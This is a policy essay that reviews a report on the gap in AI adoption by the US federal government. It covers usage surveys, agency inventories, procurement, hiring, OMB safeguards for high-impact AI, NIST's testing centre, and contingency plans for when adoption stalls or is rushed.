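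This is strong evidence against a wide gap in basic use, but it is weaker evidence about federal agencies, because Gallup's public sector includes both federal and state workers. The federal figure could be higher or lower. The private sector also has a smaller share of office jobs, where people use AI most: 40% of employees in finance used it frequently, compared with 19% in retail. Comparing federal analysts with bank analysts would probably make the government look worse. Only 37% of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% of private employees.

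Use has kept rising since then. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reported that 52% of US workers in a Gallup poll used AI in the second quarter of 2026 and 30% used it frequently, though the 30% may be a share of AI users rather than of all workers. These figures combine the public and private sectors, so they don't show whether public employees have kept pace.

Individual use is also a poor measure of the deeper redesign that most concerns Vaintrob. An official who asks a chatbot to shorten a letter every few months counts as a user, and so does one whose office has automated an entire review process. Use is shallow at many companies too. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call current adoption "widespread but shallow" because fewer than half of workers within most occupations and tasks use generative AI. So the government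 is not far behind the average employer. But Vaintrob worries most about the companies that use AI best, and an average of all private employees doesn't show how far ahead those companies are.

### What agencies use AI for

Use case inventories, the public lists of AI uses that agencies must report every year, give a better view of adoption by whole organisations. Brookings analysed the inventories from 2023 to 2025, together with federal job listings, OMB memos and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies. It counted more than 3,600 uses in 2025, 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023.

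Some of this growth came from changes in reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, after it started to include research and development, but it told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total would have grown by about 50%. Offices also disagree about what to list, and some included ordinary statistical programming languages. The inventories leave out the Defense Department, parts of the intelligence community and whatever DOGE deployed, and about 9% of the listed uses had already ended.

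A count of uses is also a poor measure of the number of users. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), agencies report certain widely used commercial AI products separately, in consolidated form. According to FedScoop, OMB official Eric Ueland said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the major agencies had given at least one leading chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. That is a large change from the government Vaintrob described, though employees who have a chatbot don't necessarily use it.

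Adoption is still uneven. Agencies with more than 15,000 employees reported 76% of all uses in 2025, up from 69% a year earlier. They listed an average of 211 uses each, compared with five at agencies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Larger agencies have more work to automate, but Brookings suspects that small ones also lack the resources to experiment. Some agencies still lack basic plans. In *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, Bracken (2026) reported that the Small Business Administration's inspector general said in September 2026 that the agency needed a generative AI strategy and a board to govern its use of AI.

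Nearly 60% of the AI uses for which agencies gave a stage were pilots or had not yet been deployed. Brookings takes this as a sign of rapid growth, but it could also mean that pilots stall. Researchers can't easily tell from the inventories, because some agencies don't give each project a permanent identifier for tracking it from year to year.

The figures on contractors give some reason to suspect that projects are stalling. Agencies' own staff and contractors had each developed about half of the projects not yet deployed, but contractors had taken part in 72% of deployed projects. Most inventory entries don't say who did the work, so both figures come from a minority of uses. Brookings suggests that agencies may have become better at building their own systems, so that the newest projects are more often in-house, or that they may be able to build prototypes but need contractors to deploy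 them.

Hiring data make the second explanation more likely. The government posted 318 technical listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 listings for full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise between the start of 2025 and March 2026. It also cut its workforce early in 2025, and recent hires were the easiest to dismiss. Brookings could not determine how many AI specialists left. The number of specialists matters more to Vaintrob's argument than the number of chatbot users, because specialists could tell whether a supplier's product works.

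The inventories also contain evidence of careless adoption. Since 2025, agencies have had to label an AI use "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people. They must also report how they test and monitor the system, among other safeguards. Agencies left out some of this information for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation. The unreported safeguards may exist, but outsiders cannot check them. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the minimum requirements or stop using the systems. FedScoop found that around that deadline, several agencies added detail to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses.

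### Agents and staff cuts

Vaintrob expected AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to be especially hard for the government to deploy. There is less evidence on agents than on chatbots, but *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that officials discussed agents at a conference in October 2026. An official at the National Institutes of Health said that his institute had used AI for personal productivity a year earlier and had since moved to applications built for particular purposes. Vaintrob hoped for this kind of change, although the official added that a research body tolerates more risk than most agencies.

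Other agencies still gain mainly from AI assistants. A State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week, or 5% of a 40-hour week. Bick and colleagues found almost the same saving, 5.4%, among Americans who used generative AI at work in late 2024. Both numbers are rough estimates, but they suggest that the department's staff save about as much time with AI as other workers did two years ago.

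Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the Agriculture Department, argued that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back. He would give them minimal privileges and let them run unsupervised only in agencies that manage risk well and constantly monitor their networks. But an adviser at Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep people involved.

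Rojas was giving his own view, and his remarks do not show that the department already runs agents this way. Vaintrob describes conspicuous failures and changes of political priority as causes of hasty automation. Rojas's remarks suggest that an agency may also turn to agents because it has lost staff, and it would then have fewer people to notice the agents' mistakes.

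## The proposed fixes, and what has been done

Because no single factor sets the pace of AI adoption, Vaintrob sorts her recommendations by their likely effect on speed and safety. Some should improve both. Others reduce risk but slow adoption slightly, or speed up adoption in chosen agencies but slightly weaken security. She adds two contingency plans in case adoption stays slow. The sorting is sensible, but *The AI Adoption Gap* mostly lists things that "we" should do without specifying who "we" are. Only Congress can lift pay caps or give a testing centre a regular budget. OMB can rewrite agencies' rules and GSA can change their contracts, but a think tank can only try to persuade them.

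Federal policy has since moved in several of the directions she proposed, though nothing suggests her report was the cause. OMB issued its two main memoranda on AI on 3 April 2025, two days after she published.

### Buying AI faster

Vaintrob expects the measures that help both speed and safety to be the easiest to put in place. Cautious officials use AI more readily when the rules are clear. If the rules don't suit the work, staff may ignore them or use AI without telling their managers. For procurement, she proposes fast-tracking systems the government has already vetted, letting one agency rely on another's security authorisation, and writing standard contract terms.

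The White House (2025) gave a similar diagnosis when it announced the memoranda. Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blamed "a widening gap in adopting AI" on bureaucracy and outdated procurement. The purchasing memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), warns agencies against costly dependence on a single supplier. Contracts must forbid suppliers from training commercial models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. Where practicable, agencies should also see a product tested in realistic conditions before they buy it. These rules do not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems, where a bad purchase could do the most damage.

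Standard contract terms took longer. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that GSA's terms for AI were due to take effect on 19 October 2026, with some changes that industry groups had requested. Common terms save each agency from negotiating its own, but a mistake in them affects every contract that uses them.

Low prices have probably done more than new rules to spread chatbots. Under a programme called OneGov, GSA negotiates discounts with software companies for the whole government, including the free year of Microsoft's Copilot. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, planned to expand its use of AI after a OneGov agreement with OpenAI, according to *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026). More than 70% of its staff already used language models. The agency kept access to four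 AI tools, which gives it some protection if one supplier raises its prices.

In autumn 2026 OneGov began moving from introductory discounts to usage-based prices. Under these, an agency that automates a whole process will pay much more than one whose staff occasionally ask a chatbot for help, and it must guess the cost long in advance to budget for it. The new prices could discourage the deeper adoption that Vaintrob cares about most, though they also give agencies a reason to drop tools that don't help.

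Security authorisation is another obstacle. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services before agencies use them. Vaintrob told a commenter on the forum that the process is so burdensome that some companies give up, which leaves agencies with fewer choices. In March 2025, GSA began an overhaul called FedRAMP 20x that replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks. GSA gave priority to AI services that August.

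How soon a new model reaches an agency still depends partly on who sells it. ChatGPT Gov could run inside the Microsoft cloud systems agencies already had, and Vaintrob suggests that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft may have made this easier. The company behind Cursor had no such shortcut. Using systems the government has already vetted is fast but favours established suppliers, and Vaintrob also wants to keep the market from becoming too concentrated.

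Another commenter thought agencies should start by using AI for procurement itself. Solicitations contain so much legal language that a bidder may need 10 to 15 minutes to work out what an agency wants to buy. An AI agent could turn a list of specifications into a compliant document, find reviewers and draft answers to bidders' questions. The commenter had tried parts of this with ChatGPT, but it had trouble with the official templates.

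### Hiring people who understand AI

Vaintrob wants the government to pay technical staff more, hire and clear them faster, give them room to advance, and train the employees it already has. Dickens objected that people with technical expertise, such as machine learning engineers, tend to favour regulation less than other people do, so hiring more of them might make regulation less likely. Vaintrob replied that without such staff, agencies would depend on outsiders.

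Her reply doesn't answer the objection, because a government can rely less on outsiders and still fill its offices with opponents of regulation. But the objection applies mainly to people who shape policy, since an engineer who dislikes regulation can still find out whether a model helps people make biological weapons.

The largest hiring effort since then is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. It plans cohorts of 1,000 fellows who will spend one or two years in technical jobs at agencies, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in the first month. A full cohort would be about six times the number of full-time AI jobs that agencies advertised between the start of 2025 and March 2026, according to Brookings, though not every fellow will be an AI specialist.

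The programme only partly serves Vaintrob's purpose. Fellows will leave at about the time they have learned how their agency works, and private-sector managers rather than career officials will lead them. The programme also adds to Dickens's worry, because a fellow who hopes to work at an AI company next year has a reason not to offend it.

Pay is still a problem. The America First Policy Institute says that pay for most federal employees is capped at $195,200, while the median software engineer at AI companies earns more than $500,000. It also complains that recruits must sell most of their shares in technology companies. That rule surely deters some good candidates, but it also keeps officials from profiting when they favour a supplier.

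Vaintrob's other proposals in this group are to standardise data across agencies, replace old computer systems, and build controlled environments for testing AI agents. In its second memorandum of April 2025, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, OMB told agencies to share custom-built code and models and told the major ones to publish plans for better data and infrastructure. But replacing old systems is expensive, and a memorandum can't appropriate money.

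### Safeguards that agencies will keep

Vaintrob argues that agencies drop burdensome safeguards when they lack the capacity to comply, especially in a crisis, when safeguards matter most. Clumsy safeguards can also increase risk, by taking effort away from better defences or by making an unsolved problem look solved. She therefore wants a few strong safeguards that are easy to follow, still work as AI improves, and can survive a crisis. She also wants agencies to automate them where possible, for instance by building continuous checks into their systems.

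Her evidence for false comfort is Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021). Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared them with earlier research on how people use automated advice. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, others let officials override the machine, and others demand "meaningful" oversight. Green found little evidence that any of these works reliably. London police, for example, judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust the output more even when it was wrong.

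Green adds that a human overseer makes a convenient scapegoat. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief's department had chosen to use the system.

Green's remedy differs from the one Vaintrob draws from the study. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win approval after public review. Vaintrob might expect a hurried agency to drop such a procedure. So the study supports her claim about false comfort but not her preference for lighter safeguards. It also doesn't support the Agriculture Department official who wanted agents to work without a human in the loop, since Green rejects leaving algorithms to run by themselves. The evidence comes mostly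 from older predictive tools, and people may be better or worse at checking a chatbot's work.

OMB's 2025 rules address some of these concerns. Vaintrob criticised the label "rights impacting" as vague. Perkins Coie's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains that OMB replaced separate categories for uses that affect rights and safety with a single category, high-impact AI. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it, so an agency can't avoid the rules by adding a nominal reviewer. Agencies must test and monitor high-impact systems, assess their effects, train and oversee the people who operate them, and offer appeals where appropriate.

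OMB also exempts small, temporary pilots and lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. Waivers existed before, but agencies must now disclose them publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and suppliers could struggle to navigate the growing body of AI guidance on top of ordinary procurement rules. This supports Vaintrob's complaint. But the new approach also leaves agencies to develop more of their own safeguards, which is hard for those with few resources.

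For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the April 2026 deadline for these safeguards. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed uses and withdrew or retired four others. The Energy Department decided that two uses of Microsoft's Copilot were not high-impact after all, which may well be right for a general office assistant. The Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, had published no update.

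The burden of compliance can't be the whole explanation, because Veterans Affairs had a lot to do and reported doing it. Agencies had also been working on similar requirements since March 2024. Weak enforcement probably matters too. Some agencies paused or retired systems, but FedScoop reported no case in which OMB forced an agency to do so.

Agencies can also loosen a safeguard by reading its scope narrowly. In August 2026 OPM advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants would probably not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). That classification depends on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. Green's evidence suggests that if a recruiter sees a ranking before reading the applications, the ranking may influence the decision more than the recruiter realises.

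### Testing models without depending on their makers

Vaintrob wants the government to build its own capacity to test advanced models, and later to require testing for high-stakes uses. Building that capacity requires staff, secure computing power, a properly funded NIST and agreements with companies. She also wants the government to fund research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work.

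The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included much of this. The America First Policy Institute lists 15 tasks that the plan gave to CAISI, NIST's testing centre. They include testing whether frontier models can help with chemical and biological weapons, advising agencies on their own evaluations, and working with research agencies on AI control.

The centre doesn't have the resources to do these 15 demanding jobs well. It has only 20 to 30 full-time employees and no regular annual appropriation, and it has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Britain has committed more than $330 million to its equivalent, though the comparison is rough because the totals may cover different periods. Among Vaintrob's recommendations, this one may have the widest gap between official support and resources.

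She also suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it, but doesn't say how. OMB did nearly the opposite within agencies, where the chief AI officer is supposed to champion AI but can also waive its safeguards. The America First Policy Institute would combine even more roles at CAISI, which would evaluate companies' models, help agencies adopt AI agents and serve as the industry's "front door" to the government. Combining these jobs makes good use of scarce experts, but the people who test a company's model would also be responsible for helping that company.

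Vaintrob's remaining safeguards are backup systems, staff who can take over when automation fails, and clear "red lines" for AI in government, with protected ways to report violations. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that red lines written only into a supplier's contract are fragile.

### Choosing which agencies to speed up

Vaintrob would concentrate on a few important agencies, because loud calls for more AI in government can lead agencies to buy weak products or ignore security. On the civilian side, she names NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the export-control office, all involved in AI security. She also names OMB and DOGE, which coordinate government resources. Her list further includes the White House's security and economic councils and bodies such as the Treasury, the State Department, the Federal Reserve and the national laboratories.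 The work would start with finding out what each agency needs, breaking its main tasks into parts and defining success. Agencies would also need assured access to frontier models in a crisis.

Most policy since then has been broader than this. OneGov offers discounts across the government, and OMB told all the major agencies to write AI strategies. The clearest case of targeted acceleration is a June 2026 directive from President Trump, reported in DiMolfetta (2026), *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*. The directive tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster, work more closely with AI companies, and protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Vaintrob would welcome the protection, but she had warned against focusing too much on military uses because of how other countries might respond. She also suspected that developers neglect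 agencies with small budgets, and suggested building tools for places like NIST.

### A similar plan with a different motive

The America First Policy Institute shares Vaintrob's view that the government is dangerously behind and recommends many of the same fixes. It mainly fears that the United States will lose a technological race, and it wants agencies to become "agile, lethal". Vaintrob considers such a race one of the dangers of adoption.

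The institute's plan is much more specific about who should act. Congress would give CAISI $50 million to $100 million a year. It would also spend $50 million to cover a third of each Tech Force fellow's pay, which implies full pay of about $150,000 per fellow. Congress would let the Pentagon buy AI without dividing the money between research, procurement and maintenance, since developers of modern software do all three at once. More civilian agencies would gain "other transaction authority", which lets them make agreements outside the usual procurement rules. Vaintrob also wants to expand this authority.

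The institute also identifies a shortage of computing power secure enough for classified work, which Vaintrob mentions only briefly. In 2025 the US military command for the Middle East acquired 28 advanced Nvidia chips and described this as a huge gain, while companies were building data centres with tens of thousands. The institute proposes secure government facilities with at least 100,000 such chips, perhaps within 18 months.

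The plan would also write the chief AI officers and CAISI into law, which is a strength because a new administration can cancel a memorandum, as OMB did to its predecessors' guidance in April 2025. The institute would have NIST write stricter guidance for AI agents in intelligence work than in routine administration, which fits Vaintrob's approach. But it treats risk mostly as a security problem that holds back adoption, and gives much less attention to the power that suppliers or officials might gain from AI.

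### If the government never catches up

Vaintrob calls her first contingency scenario "state collapse", meaning that state capacity collapses and the federal government remains largely ineffective and vulnerable. Independent auditors could then examine AI systems, with federal authorisation or without any federal help. State governments, countries such as Britain and the Netherlands, or international bodies could take on some oversight. Others could help companies write internal safety rules, cooperate with one another and develop technical protections that don't depend on regulation.

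Most alternatives to federal action lack authority over AI companies. An auditor with no legal powers sees only what a company chooses to show. Britain can pay for serious testing, but it can't stop an American company from releasing a model in the United States. States can pass binding laws, though the veto of California's SB 1047 shows that this isn't easy. Working directly with companies requires the least from government, but it depends on the self-regulation that Vaintrob considers dangerous. It may still be the best option left if the government has failed.

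Dickens saw no need to map out scenarios in which safety regulation fails, but the lack of regulation he complained about makes this plan more useful. Federal testing of unreleased models already depends on companies' consent, so independent auditors and company safety rules are worth supporting now, whether or not the government later collapses.

Another commenter suggested relying on contractors, who adopt technology faster than agencies, or on a donor-funded think tank that would use AI to advise officials. Vaintrob thought contractors were perhaps the most likely way for things to go well, but she worried about a government with almost no AI capacity of its own. She doubted that a think tank would get the data it needed or the attention of the right officials.

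### If it catches up in a panic

The second plan is for rushed adoption. Vaintrob proposes recruiting standby teams of experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, and writing instructions for introducing AI quickly but as safely as possible. Outsiders would also test the leading tools continuously, vet their makers and build monitoring systems that agencies could install quickly. Dickens was moderately in favour of emergency capacity but wanted to know the exact situations in which it would prevent a catastrophe.

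There is also the practical objection that a tool prepared by outsiders must still go through approval, purchasing and staff training in the middle of a crisis, which could take as long as building one inside the government. Preparation therefore helps most when officials approve it before a crisis, for example by authorising a monitoring tool, signing a contract to activate later, or giving experts security clearances.

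Vaintrob suggests borrowing people under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies take temporary staff from universities, nonprofits and similar organisations. But most AI experts work for companies, which the act doesn't cover. The America First Policy Institute proposes a Tech Force Reserve whose members could keep their private-sector jobs and work for the government for up to 130 days a year. It would begin with a Pentagon pilot, and Congress could provide $100 million for the pilot's pay and security clearances.

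This reserve could answer much of the practical objection, because its members would already have clearances when a crisis began. But they would still be employed by companies that might be selling the government its emergency AI systems, so agencies would need to decide in advance which purchases each member must stay out of.
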